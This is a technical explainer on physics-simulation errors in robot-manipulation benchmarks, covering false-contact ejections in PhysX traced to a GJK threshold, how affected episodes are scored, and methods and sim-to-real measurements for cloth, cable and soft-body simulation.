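Fast objects can also pass through thin walls, a problem called tunneling. An object moving at 3 metres per second covers 12 mm in a 4-millisecond step, so a small bead could be in front of a 5 mm wall at the end of one step and behind it at the end of the next. Continuous collision detection checks for impacts between steps. NVIDIA describes two versions in PhysX. The first considers only straight-line motion, moves the object to its first impact and, by default, drops the rest of that step's time. The second starts creating contacts earlier for fast objects and also handles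 fast rotation, but an object can still pass through a wall if the solver accelerates it during the step.

### What engines do with an overlap

PhysX tries to remove an overlap between objects within a single step, so it pushes them apart faster when the overlap is larger. This can send the objects flying, a problem NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* covers under the heading "Overlapping objects explode". MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps, with a default time constant of 20 milliseconds.

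Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these responses in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. They placed a simulated 10-gram can at 300 positions in a basket, and at nearly all of them the can overlapped the basket by at least 5 mm. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and ended up at least 4 cm away.

| Engine and settings | Cans thrown | Exit speed |
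|---|---|---|
| PhysX, original settings | 91% | 8.8 m/s |
| PhysX, can ten times as heavy | 90% | 6.9 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.8 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 2.0 m/s |

The advice on collisions in NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* includes using heavier objects and more solver iterations. Neither helped here, and the extra iterations nearly doubled the exit speed. Lowering the maximum separation speed did help, but at 0.1 metres per second the can and basket stay merged for about 0.17 seconds. MuJoCo's gentler response also depends on its settings. Shortening the time constant to make impact forces more realistic makes violent ejections more likely.

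The overlaps in this test were real, so the test doesn't show how often each engine reports false ones. Real overlaps can also arise during a simulation. When Zhou and colleagues dropped a heavy cube on a light one in PhysX, the two overlapped by up to 32 mm and the light cube shot out at 63 metres per second, almost five times the speed gravity could have given it. This didn't happen in MuJoCo.

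### A can thrown out of a basket

RoboTwin 2.0 is a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on SAPIEN and PhysX. In one episode, the robot put a can inside a basket and let go. In a single physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it, and it flew out of the basket. The step added 2.4 joules, enough to lift the can 24 metres. The benchmark recorded a failure for the policy, LingBot-VA, a neural network that predicts future video together with the robot's actions.

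Because the jump takes only one physics step, a video shows the can flying but not what launched it. Zhou and colleagues therefore built SimuGuard, a plugin that records the motor commands before each physics step and every object's position, velocity and contacts afterward. They call this kind of ejection a contact artifact, meaning motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity accounts for.

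SimuGuard looks for an object that touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond step. The object must then travel at least 4 cm, either in free flight or in violent contact with its container. To rule out ordinary falls, SimuGuard requires the object's speed to be at least 1.5 times √(2gΔz), the speed that gravity gives it over a fall of height Δz. After a 10 cm fall, for example, the object must reach 2.1 metres per second. It also discards the event if the robot was pushing something, such as the basket, that carried the object along at a similar speed.

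SimuGuard can then replay the episode by rebuilding the scene and applying the recorded motor commands from the first step. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* recommends restarting from the beginning because PhysX uses internal contact data that it can't save and restore. In a check of 96 failed episodes with 2.4 million physics steps, every recorded value matched in the replay. To test a possible cause, SimuGuard changes one parameter 0.1 seconds before the artifact. Everything before that is identical, so any later difference comes from the change. When the separation speed was limited, the can stayed in the basket and the episode passed.

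### The threshold behind the false contacts

One step before the can flew out, the nearest pieces of the can and basket wall involved in the false contact were 21 mm apart. PhysX then reported an overlap of 27.5 mm. The can moved less than 1 mm during the step, so it couldn't have entered the wall that far. Across the 99 artifacts that Zhou and colleagues recorded in this task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 mm.

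The error comes from a safeguard in GJK. If a triangle is so thin that it is practically a line, calculations with it become unreliable, and PhysX treats it as a line segment. Version 5.3.1 does this when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

where ab and ac are two sides of the triangle in metres. The length of the cross product is twice the triangle's area, so the rule rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, even one with a perfectly good shape. Small pieces of a thin wall often fall below this limit. GJK then stops early and returns two points that aren't the closest ones. Based on these points, PhysX can select a face on the far side of a piece and measure from there. The gap plus the thickness of the piece then comes out as an overlap.

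PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 square millimetres. But SAPIEN still included version 5.3.1, so the error remained in RoboTwin. Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions of 20 false contacts and four real ones. The code reported all 24 with the old threshold but only the four real ones with the new threshold.

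### How many failures the artifacts explain

LingBot-VA failed 44 times in five RoboTwin tasks that involve thin-walled containers, and 40 of these failures contained an artifact. In the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures did.

An artifact in a failed episode didn't necessarily cause the failure. Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 failed episodes, limiting the thrown object's separation speed to 1 metre per second for 0.3 seconds around the artifact, and 21 succeeded. Another 19 episodes had originally succeeded despite an artifact, since a thrown can may land back in the basket. Of these, 10 failed in the replay.

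The artifacts also influenced which episodes counted. RoboTwin first runs a scripted demonstration that uses every object's exact position, and skips the starting state if the demonstration fails. It skipped 22 starting states in the can task. Artifacts occurred in 16 of them, and the demonstration succeeded in 13 of those 16 when the separation speed was limited.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the threshold in a copy of SAPIEN and ran the policies again. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the released engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. Of the 83 starts that both tests shared, eight succeeded only in the repaired engine and two only in the released one, a difference that could still be due to chance. A larger test of HyVLA, a policy that chooses actions from camera images and a written instruction, gives stronger evidence.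 HyVLA improved from 179 to 196 successes in 200 episodes, and its artifacts fell from 30 to 0. The repair didn't make tasks easier in general, since LingBot-VA succeeded 719 times out of 780 in 39 other tasks, compared with 721 before.

In another comparison, the repaired engine ranked five policies in the same order as a real robot did, apart from a tie for first place, while the released engine put the robot's fourth-best policy first. This evidence is limited because the top four policies had similar scores on the robot (24, 23, 21 and 20 out of 30) and the real tasks only partly matched the simulated ones. The matching order also depends on counting only HyVLA's first 100 episodes in the repaired engine. Including the later 200 raises its success rate from 94% to about 97% and moves it from fourth to third.

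### Four ways to score the affected episodes

Benchmark designers who can't repair their physics engine have to decide how to count episodes in which an artifact occurs. Zhou and colleagues compare four scores for the five container tasks.

| Score | Treatment of affected episodes | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Count the original result | Every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
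| Replay | Repeat the recorded actions with a brief speed limit | The policy would have chosen the same actions without the ejection | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | Leave them out | They are as hard as the other episodes | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New episodes | Run the policy again with the speed limit always on | The limit changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

Excluding the affected episodes reverses the order of the two policies. For LingBot-VA, it removes 40 of the 44 failures but only 19 of the 216 successes, so its success rate rises steeply. That rate would be 75.8% if all 59 affected episodes had failed and 98.5% if all had succeeded.

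Leaving the speed limit on throughout changes the task. With the limit on, LingBot-VA placed an object in a basket in 10 of 20 episodes, down from 18, although only two of the original episodes had an artifact.

Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay score because it changes little, but exclusion came closer to the results in the repaired engine, which were 98% for LingBot-VA and about 97% for HyVLA. One likely reason is that recorded actions can't adjust to an object's new position the way a policy can. Exclusion would be less accurate in a benchmark where artifacts occur mostly in episodes that the policy would have failed anyway.

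### Smaller effects elsewhere

Over all 50 RoboTwin tasks, excluding the affected episodes raises LingBot-VA's success rate only from 90.8% to 93.0%. Artifacts were rare in the two MuJoCo benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues audited, both sets of household tasks. They appeared in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes. In RoboDojo, excluding the affected episodes didn't change the ranking of the eight policies.

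SimuGuard's flags also need human review. In RoboTwin's can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. But only 26% of flagged episodes contained a real artifact in RoboLab, a set of 120 tasks in Isaac Sim, and only 30% did in RoboDojo. Many of RoboLab's false alarms came from a rack sliding on a table or from objects dropping at the start. After review, the success rates of two policies in RoboLab rose from 28.1% to 28.5% and from 8.8% to 9.1%. Weak policies gain little from such corrections because they would have failed most of the affected episodes anyway.

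Changing the threshold won't remove every false contact. In RoboDojo, PhysX reported an overlap of about 13 mm between a tube and a rack on a GPU, but none on a CPU from the same state. Zhou and colleagues haven't found the cause.

The audit found two other errors. In LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place objects inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes the objects out at up to 1.83 metres per second, but they come to rest before the policy takes over. The policy succeeded in 96.2% of episodes that began this way and 94.8% of the others, so the error had no visible effect on success.

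In RoboLab, objects sometimes stuck to an open gripper. Of 4,800 episodes, SimuGuard flagged 179 in which an object was touching only the fingers half a second after they opened and then moved at least 10 cm with them. Zhou and colleagues watched 20 of these and confirmed that the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it in 10. In one case, a drill hung from a finger beyond the edge of the table.

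### Drops, collisions and peak forces

False contacts can make a count of dropped objects too high or too low. A can that flies out of a basket looks like a drop, so for LingBot-VA the count could wrongly include up to 59 of the 260 container-task episodes, 19 of which the benchmark scored as successes. The count would also miss the drill that stuck to the finger when it should have fallen.

A thrown can may also hit other objects and add collisions that the robot didn't cause. In LIBERO, a collision counter that starts with the first physics step could record impacts before the policy acts. Starting the counter when the policy takes over, after 0.75 seconds, would avoid this.

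False contacts especially distort peak forces, because a single one can set the maximum for a whole episode. While a robot was putting a mug into a microwave in LIBERO, MuJoCo reported a contact 243 mm deep and a force of 412 newtons between the mug and a plate of the microwave. MuJoCo's own distance calculation gave 1.4 mm. In RoboDojo, a false contact gave a 60-gram tube an impulse of 1.08 newton-seconds in one 4-millisecond step. That is an average force of 270 newtons, more than 400 times the tube's weight.

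SimuGuard could miss a false force that doesn't throw anything, such as one between a robot arm and a heavy table. A developer can also check the overlap between two objects directly, because a real overlap can't grow in one step by more than the objects moved. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 18 flagged RoboDojo episodes in which the overlap had grown by over 2 mm more than this, and found real artifacts in 15. A safety test could apply this check to every contact whose force exceeds the limit, and have someone inspect the suspicious ones before counting them against the robot.

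## How engines represent cloth, cables and soft bodies

An engine can describe the pose of a rigid mug with six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. A towel can bend anywhere, so the engine has to store its shape as many points. A grid of 64 by 64 points has 12,288 coordinates, and each point pulls on its neighbours. The methods below differ in how they compute these pulls and in whether their settings can be measured on real fabric.

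### Mass-spring networks

The simplest method gives each point a mass and connects neighbouring points with springs. A spring of stiffness k and rest length L₀, stretched to length L, pulls with a force of

F = k·(L − L₀),

usually with some damping added. Diagonal springs resist shearing, and springs that skip a point resist bending.

The stiffness k describes each spring, not the material. A cord of ten springs in a row, each with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, has an overall stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. If a developer divides the same cord into 20 such springs to make it look smoother, the overall stiffness drops to 50, and the cord stretches twice as far under the same load.

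Stiff springs also need very short physics steps. In a chain of one-gram points joined by springs with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the usual scheme of updating velocity and then position becomes unstable if the step is longer than √(m/k), or about 0.3 milliseconds, and the points can fly apart.

### Position-based dynamics

Position-based dynamics (PBD) avoids this instability by moving the points directly instead of computing forces. It stores the points and a list of constraints, such as C = L − L₀ = 0 for a thread that shouldn't stretch. In each step, the engine first moves every point as if nothing held it. It then goes through the constraints and shifts the points to reduce each error:

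Δx = k·s·M⁻¹·∇C, with s = −C/(∇C·M⁻¹·∇Cᵀ).

Here M contains the masses, so lighter points move farther, and ∇C is the direction in which C grows fastest. The factor k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the error that one pass removes.

If k is 0.1, each pass leaves 90% of the stretch, so 35% remains after 10 passes (0.9¹⁰) and only 0.5% after 50. The fabric's apparent stiffness therefore depends on the number of passes. Suppose a 10-gram piece of cloth hangs from a fixed point by one such constraint, and the simulator uses 4-millisecond steps. With 10 passes per step, the constraint acts like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,200 newtons per metre. With 50 passes, it is about a hundred times stiffer. Halving the step at the same number of passes makes the constraint four times stiffer. Adding passes to fix one object in a scene also changes every other object.

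Macklin, Müller and Chentanez (2016), in *XPBD*, largely removed this dependence by adding a compliance α, the inverse of stiffness. For each constraint, their method keeps a running total λ of the corrections so far and computes the next one as

Δλ = (−C − α̃·λ)/(∇C·M⁻¹·∇Cᵀ + α̃), with α̃ = α/Δt².

The points then move by M⁻¹·∇Cᵀ·Δλ. Once the accumulated correction matches the force a real spring would exert at that stretch, the numerator is zero, so further passes change nothing. With α = 0.001 metres per newton, the 10-gram piece of cloth stretches by 0.098 mm regardless of the number of passes or the step length.

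A full cloth has thousands of linked constraints, and correcting one disturbs others. Macklin and colleagues simulated a hanging cloth with about 24,000 constraints, using 20, 40, 80 and 160 passes. The cloth became stiffer and more damped with more passes under PBD but behaved much the same under XPBD, which typically took less than 2% more computing time.

XPBD also provides forces, since λ divided by Δt² is the force along the constraint. In a hanging chain of 20 points, the largest error in the force at the top was 6% with 50 passes, 2% with 100 and 0.5% with 1,000. Macklin and colleagues calculated these errors against a more exact solver rather than a real chain, so they measure only how well XPBD solves its own equations. XPBD needs as many passes as PBD to make a material stiff, and if it stops too early, the cloth is softer than its compliance setting implies.

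### Finite elements

The finite element method divides a sheet into triangles or a solid into tetrahedra. The engine computes strain by comparing each element's current shape with its rest shape, and a material law converts strain into stress. The usual parameters are Young's modulus, which measures resistance to stretching, and Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material narrows when stretched. Both describe the material, so a finer mesh doesn't require new values. Many damage models use the computed stress as input.

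The simplest material law counts large rotations as stretching, so a strongly bent sponge swells. A co-rotated law avoids most of this by measuring strain in a frame that turns with each element. A neo-Hookean law suits soft rubber and stays stable under extreme deformation, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *FEM and deformable objects questions*, but high stiffness is harder to reach because the solver converges slowly. Genesis' *FEMSolver* offers both co-rotated and neo-Hookean laws. With any law, a coarse mesh can bend much less easily than the real object, and a fine mesh takes longer to compute.

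Measurable parameters help only if users set them to measured values. Isaac Lab's *Using the VBD Solver*, a guide to deformable objects in NVIDIA's robot-learning framework, lists two stiffness parameters that each default to 100,000 pascals. Together they correspond to a Young's modulus of 0.25 megapascals, typical of very soft rubber. The default density is 1 kilogram per cubic metre, which is less than that of air. At that density, a 10 cm cube of sponge would weigh one gram, so almost any grip could lift it.

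### Vertex block descent

The finite element method determines the forces inside a body, but the engine still has to solve for the motion. XPBD can do this by treating each element's strain as a constraint. Newton's main solver for deformable objects uses a different method, vertex block descent (VBD). It looks for the positions x that minimize

(x − x̃)ᵀ·M·(x − x̃)/(2Δt²) + elastic energy + contact energy,

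where x̃ is where the points would go without elastic or contact forces.

VBD moves one point at a time to where this total is lower, holding its neighbours fixed. Each move requires solving a small problem with three unknowns. Points that don't affect each other directly can move simultaneously, so Newton sorts the points into groups beforehand and moves all the points in a group in parallel on a GPU.

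The solver makes 10 passes per step by default. Extra passes bring the cloth closer to the stiffness the user has set, whereas in PBD they make it stiffer without limit. According to Isaac Lab, stiffer materials usually need more passes or shorter steps.

### Chains and rods for cables

Many robotics simulators build a cable from rigid capsules connected by ball joints, because a rigid-body engine can handle these without a new solver. The engine stores the pose of each capsule, and springs in the joints resist bending. If a cable has bending stiffness EI and the capsules have length ℓ, each joint needs a stiffness of EI/ℓ. Halving the capsule length without doubling the joint stiffness makes the cable bend twice as easily.

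*DeformX* (Yang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) argues that such chains oversimplify how bending and twisting affect each other, and often need extensive manual tuning. It also describes general soft-body methods as inefficient for cables, because a long, thin object needs many small elements. It instead uses a Cosserat rod, which stores points along the cable's centre line and an orientation for each segment, and computes stretching, shearing, bending and twisting from the material's Young's modulus and shear modulus. Discrete elastic rods are a related but simpler model that stores only the points and a twist angle for each segment, and leaves out shearing.

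The drawback of the Cosserat rod is that it needs very short time steps. Yang and colleagues' rod engine typically needs steps of about 10 microseconds, while Isaac Sim, which simulates the robot, advances in steps of about 10 milliseconds. The rod engine therefore takes about a thousand steps for each robot step and has to estimate how the gripper is moving during them.

In Newton, VBD simulates a cable as short bodies connected by special joints. Sample code from NVIDIA describes a cable 6 mm thick with a stretching stiffness of 10¹² newtons and a bending stiffness of 3 newton-square-metres. A solid cable of that thickness would need a material over 100,000 times as stiff as steel to match the first value, but one somewhat less stiff than aluminium to match the second. The high stretching stiffness keeps the cable at a constant length, which is reasonable for predicting its path. But if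 a robot pulls the cable taut, the computed force could rise much faster than in a real cable.

Since version 1.5.0, Newton has had an experimental cable model that treats stretching, shearing, bending and twisting separately, according to humanoid.guide's *Newton v1.5.0 adds vectorized joint control for robot simulation*. A friction model, off by default, lets a cable stay partly bent after a robot lets go of it.

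### The material point method

Dough, wet soil and crumbling foam change shape too much for a fixed mesh. The material point method (MPM) represents them as particles that carry mass, velocity and a record of their deformation. In each step, the engine transfers these quantities to a grid, computes the forces there, and uses them to move the particles. Each step starts with a fresh grid, so its cells can't become tangled.

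Newton uses MPM for grains and for materials that deform permanently. The method suits cloth poorly because the grid can't resolve anything thinner than a cell. With 1 cm cells, two objects can affect each other before they touch. A stretched lump can also break because its particles have moved too far apart for the grid to connect them. The stretch at which this happens depends on the cell size and the particle spacing, not on the material's strength.

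### Why cloth passes through things

With any of these methods, the engine also has to keep cloth from passing through itself and the gripper. Fabric is often less than a millimetre thick, so two layers can easily swap sides within one physics step. The engine can push an intruding object back out of a solid, but a sheet has no inside to push it out of, so after two layers have crossed, the contact force may hold them apart on the wrong sides.

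Engines often make cloth artificially thick to prevent this. Isaac Lab's default particle radius is 8 mm, so two flat fingers start to press on the cloth when they are 16 mm apart. The default distance for contact between layers is 5 mm, so a towel folded into eight layers would be about 35 mm thick, even if the real one measured 4 mm.

Giving the points a radius doesn't necessarily close the gaps between them. On a towel 1 m wide with 64 points along each side, the points are about 16 mm apart. If each point has a radius of 8 mm and the engine checks only the points for contact with the robot, a prong up to about 6 mm thick can pass through the middle of a grid square.

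Some engines skip contact between layers of cloth. Newton's XPBD solver doesn't support it, and its VBD solver leaves it off by default because of the extra computation. When a user turns it on, VBD stores the possible contacts for each point and edge in lists of fixed length. If a crumpled cloth needs more entries than the lists hold, the solver can miss collisions.

Incremental potential contact (IPC) prevents intersections by design. It minimizes an energy like the one in VBD, with an added barrier for every pair of surfaces closer than a chosen distance d̂:

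b(d) = −(d − d̂)²·ln(d/d̂).

The barrier is zero at d = d̂ and grows without limit as the gap d approaches zero. If d̂ is 1 mm, then compared with a gap of 0.5 mm, the repelling force is about ten times as strong at 0.1 mm and about 90 times as strong at 0.01 mm. Before each move, the solver also calculates when the first collision would happen and stops short of it, so a scene that starts without intersections never acquires any. This does not guarantee accurate friction or realistic contact forces.

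This takes a lot of computing time because the solver repeats the collision search and solves a large system of equations many times per step. In NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation*, a VBD demonstration of a robot arm handling cloth runs at about 30 frames per second. NVIDIA describes it as free of penetration and over 300 times faster than a GPU version of IPC, though the speedup is the company's own figure for one scene. Isaac Lab's guide to the same solver includes advice on what to do when rigid objects visibly pass through soft ones, so the guarantee may not hold for users' own settings.

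### Attaching cloth to the gripper

Pinching cloth is hard to simulate because it combines thin layers, friction and two stiff fingers, so many developers don't simulate the pinch itself. Instead, the simulator fixes the nearest cloth points to the fingers when the gripper closes and releases them when it opens. PyBullet has a function that anchors points of a soft body to a robot link in this way. Ayoobi recommended a similar shortcut for rigid objects, using a fixed joint.

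A cloth attached to the gripper can't slip. If two real fingers each press on a towel with 10 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.5, the towel slides out once the robot pulls with more than 10 newtons. In the simulation, the robot could drag a snagged towel with any force its motors allow. A real towel might also tear, but without a damage model the simulated one only stretches.

The shortcut also hides missed grasps. If the simulator attaches every point within 1 cm of the fingertips, a robot that closes its gripper 5 mm above the towel still picks it up. If a real robot made this mistake in 20 of 100 attempts, none of those 20 would count as failures in the simulation. The same rule would attach both layers of a folded towel, so the simulation can't show whether the robot can pick up only the top one.

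Raising friction can have nearly the same effect. Isaac Lab's sample setup for lifting a soft object uses a friction coefficient of 5, ten times the default for soft contact, and the guide recommends more friction if the robot can't lift the object. At a coefficient of 5, a grip of 10 newtons per finger could resist a pull of 100 newtons, ten times as much as the real fingers above.

Attaching the cloth to the gripper is reasonable for testing how a robot folds a towel it already holds firmly. Developers who also want to count lost grips could attach the cloth only if the fingers touch it, and release it when the pull exceeds 2·μ·N. The forces from XPBD would be accurate enough for this in many cases.

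Treating other parts of the scene as immovable can also hide failures. *RoboSimStudio* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that wiped a bar with a sponge. In simulation, where the bar's support couldn't move, the wiped area rose to 100% after 14 rounds of improvement. The real robot also completed the task, but in one attempt it pushed the support out of place and the sponge lost contact.

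### What the engines offer in late 2026

| Engine | Methods for deformable objects | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Deformable meshes of lines, triangles or tetrahedra, with finite-element elasticity; chains of bodies for cables | No separate solvers for different materials |
| Isaac Sim with PhysX | Finite elements for soft bodies | Older features deprecated, newer ones in beta |
| Bullet | Mass-spring networks; neo-Hookean finite elements | Self-collision is optional |
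| Newton | VBD for cloth, cables and solids; XPBD; a cloth solver from the company Style3D; MPM | No contact between cloth layers in XPBD; some cable features experimental |

The status of PhysX's features comes from NVIDIA's *Deformable Bodies* (2025). Isaac Sim can also run Newton, but not necessarily with all of Newton's solvers. In version 6.0.1, the built-in Newton supported rigid bodies and joints but no cables or other deformable objects, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *[Isaac Sim 6.0.1] Newton Engine Cable (Cosserat Rod) Example (cable_twist) Support*. NVIDIA says version 6.2 includes Newton 1.6.1. Isaac Lab users can already select VBD, though Isaac Lab's *Newton Backend* calls it experimental. Outside these four engines, Genesis' *Physics Engine* lists solvers for PBD, finite elements and MPM, and a component for IPC.

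A cloth or cable solver also has to exchange forces with the solver that moves the robot. With one-way coupling, as in NVIDIA's cloth demonstration, the robot pushes the cloth but the cloth doesn't push back. This is harmless for a light towel. But if a robot pulls on a snagged cable, the simulated arm keeps moving as if the cable weren't there, with no extra load on its motors. Newton's cable example uses two-way coupling, in which the cable's force is applied to the robot one time step late.

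Chen and colleagues used Newton, with outside engines for some soft bodies, to build 18 simulated tasks with rigid objects, cables, cloth and soft bodies. A user watched each real task and adjusted stiffness, damping and contact settings until the simulated motion looked similar. Matching motion alone doesn't show whether a simulated towel pulls on the gripper as hard as the real one.

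## Measured gap for cloth, cables and soft bodies

Researchers compare a simulated towel with a real one by filming the real towel with a depth camera, because they can't measure the position of every point on it. The camera records a cloud of points on the towel's visible surface, and the researchers calculate how far this cloud lies from the simulated cloth.

### Distances between two cloths

The most common measure is the Chamfer distance. For each point v of the simulated mesh V, it takes the distance to the nearest point p of the real cloud P, and then averages over the mesh:

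CD(V, P) = (1/|V|)·Σ_v min_p |v − p|.

The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances instead of the average. The two main cloth benchmarks, from 2023 and 2025, add up the errors along the three axes instead of using the straight-line distance, so a 7 cm error in their results is a straight-line distance of between 4 and 7 cm.

Neither measure shows whether matching parts of the cloth are in the same place. If the simulated towel lies flat but is rotated 180 degrees from the real one, both distances are zero, although every corner is in the wrong place.

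The direction of the comparison also matters, because a test that reports only one direction can miss a failed fold completely. Suppose a robot folds a real 70 cm towel in half, but in the simulation the towel slips out of the gripper and stays flat. Every point of the real towel lies on the simulated one, so the Chamfer distance from real to simulated is almost zero. Half of the simulated towel has no real cloth underneath, so the distance from simulated to real is about 9 cm. If the simulated towel folds and the real one stays flat, the two distances swap.

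### Flinging and dragging a rag

*Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues, 2023) tested four simulators by measuring the distance between simulated and real cloth. The simulators were MuJoCo, Bullet, Flex (an NVIDIA engine that uses position-based dynamics) and SOFA (an open-source engine with roots in surgical simulation). Two robot arms held a 50 by 70 cm cloth by two corners, using a towel, a chequered rag and a linen rag in turn. In the fast task, the arms flung the cloth through the air. In the slow task, they lowered it onto a table and dragged it. In the simulations, the researchers moved the held corners directly, so the cloth couldn't slip.

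The researchers first used two automatic search methods to fit each engine's cloth parameters to each fabric and movement. The scores come from the same movements used for fitting, so they are probably close to the best these versions of the engines could do. The table gives the average Chamfer distance over the three fabrics.

| Engine | Fast task | Slow task |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA | 6.9 cm | 8.8 cm |
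| MuJoCo | 7.2 cm | 7.9 cm |
| Bullet | 13.0 cm | 9.0 cm |
| Flex | 16.4 cm | 7.6 cm |

Blanco-Mulero and colleagues conclude that the gap is largest for fast movements. In their measurements, Bullet and Flex did worse in the fast task than in the slow one, but MuJoCo and SOFA did slightly better. The slow task also includes contact and friction, whereas the team scored the fast task, a fling, only until the cloth reached the table, after about three seconds. An engine that handles free motion well and contact badly could therefore score better in the fast task.

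The team also measured how far the real fabrics lay from one another. In the slow task, these distances were 1.8 to 2.4 cm, while the smallest error of any engine on any fabric was 7.2 cm. In the fast task, the distances were 2.3 to 5.4 cm and the smallest error was 6.1 cm. In both tasks, a recording of a different real fabric would therefore have been a more accurate prediction than the output of any of the four engines.

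This comparison somewhat overstates the engines' error. A depth camera can't see the cloth inside a fold or behind another part of the cloth, but the simulated mesh has points there, and they add to the error even if they are in the right place. Two real recordings from the same camera miss similar areas, so this problem affects them less.

The length of the physics step also mattered. At 10 steps per second, Bullet and MuJoCo became unstable. Shorter steps greatly improved MuJoCo but hardly changed Flex and SOFA, and in some cases they increased the error. Blanco-Mulero and colleagues conclude that developers need to refit the cloth parameters whenever they change the step length.

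### Garments and simulated grippers

Clothes are harder to simulate than rags because they have seams, pleats and several layers. In *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared simulations of seven garments, from a T-shirt to a coat, with recordings of two robot arms lifting the real garments by the shoulders, flinging them or folding them. They measured the fabrics' stretching and bending stiffness on laboratory machines.

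They simulated the movements in two ways. In the first, the simulator moved the held points of the garment directly, as in the earlier benchmark. In the second, it also simulated the robot, whose gripper had to hold the garment. The table shows the average Chamfer distance over the seven garments, this time measured from real to simulated cloth.

| Movement | PyBullet | Isaac Sim | GarmentDynamics |
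|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, points moved directly | 2.7 cm | 3.3 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Lift, points moved directly | 3.9 cm | 4.0 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Fling, points moved directly | 6.4 cm | 6.1 cm | 4.1 cm |
| Fold, with gripper | 5.6 cm | 4.2 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Lift, with gripper | 19.9 cm | 13.4 cm | 4.1 cm |

Hu and colleagues built GarmentDynamics, the simulator that performed best in their benchmark. Some of them work at Style3D, whose cloth solver is also available in Newton. They designed GarmentDynamics to use measured fabric properties directly, but the position-based cloth they tested in Isaac Sim has no exact equivalent of a measured stiffness, so the benchmark suits their simulator. Its lead is still consistent, with few exceptions. One is the largest single error when folding a hoodie, which was 15 cm in GarmentDynamics and under 10 cm in the other two simulators.

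When the points were moved directly, flinging produced about twice the error of folding in all three simulators. Speed explains only part of the difference. Flinging moves the whole garment, while folding leaves much of it where it started on the table, which keeps the average error low.

The gripper affected the error more than speed did. In Isaac Sim, simulating the grip more than tripled the error for a lift, to 13.4 cm, which was over twice the error for a fling without a gripper. Hu and colleagues report that garments in Isaac Sim often twisted or inflated as soon as the gripper touched them. In PyBullet, the gripper often missed the garment or passed through it. PyBullet's average error of 20 cm therefore mainly reflects garments that stayed on the table while the real ones hung in the air, and is a poor measure of how well it simulates hanging cloth.

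Attaching cloth to the gripper, the common shortcut for simulating a pinch, therefore removes most of the measured error in a lift. This helps only if the real gripper reliably holds the garment. Hu and colleagues give no results for a fling with a simulated gripper, which would combine both difficulties.

They also ran GarmentDynamics on the chequered rag from the 2023 benchmark. In the slow task, its error was 3.9 cm, compared with 7.2 cm for Flex, the best of the other engines, so nearly half of Flex's error was avoidable even with the camera's blind spots. In the fast task, its error was only slightly lower than MuJoCo's, at 6.2 cm compared with 6.7 cm. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the recorded paths of the held corners. If they are right, some of the apparent simulation error in fast movements comes from the recordings. The motion of fast-moving cloth also depends on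 air resistance, which is hard to fit.

### A rope that swings and a cable that doesn't

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how accurately cables need to be simulated. In the first, Yang and colleagues compared their own Cosserat rod engine with a chain of rigid capsules in Isaac Sim. To calibrate both, they fixed one end of a 2-metre rope to the ground and the other to a robot arm, which moved back and forth 1.2 times per second. They tracked 20 markers along the rope and adjusted each simulator until its rope moved like the real one. After calibration, both simulators had similarly small errors.

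They then trained a policy in each simulator to swing the rope so that its free tip passed as close as possible to a target. The learning method, rewards and robot were the same across simulators. They ran each learned motion ten times on the real robot, without correcting it during the swing. The table shows the closest distance between tip and target.

| Target | Chain, simulated | Chain, real average | Rod, simulated | Rod, real average |
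|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.9 cm | 15.1 cm | 4.2 cm | 6.6 cm |
| Second | 4.4 cm | 25.9 cm | 1.4 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Third | 4.3 cm | 30.4 cm | 3.3 cm | 5.8 cm |

The calibration motion was vigorous. With an amplitude of 20 cm, the robot's hand reached an acceleration of about 11 metres per second squared, slightly more than gravity. But both ends of the rope were held during calibration, whereas in the task one end was free to whip around. Apparently, two models can give similar results for a rope held at both ends and different results for one with a free end. The calibration errors and the success in simulation alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either model.

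The rod engine is the team's own work, and the results cover one rope and three targets. Each simulator also led to a different swing, and some swings may be more sensitive to small errors than others, so the chain's failure could come partly from the motions the policy happened to find.

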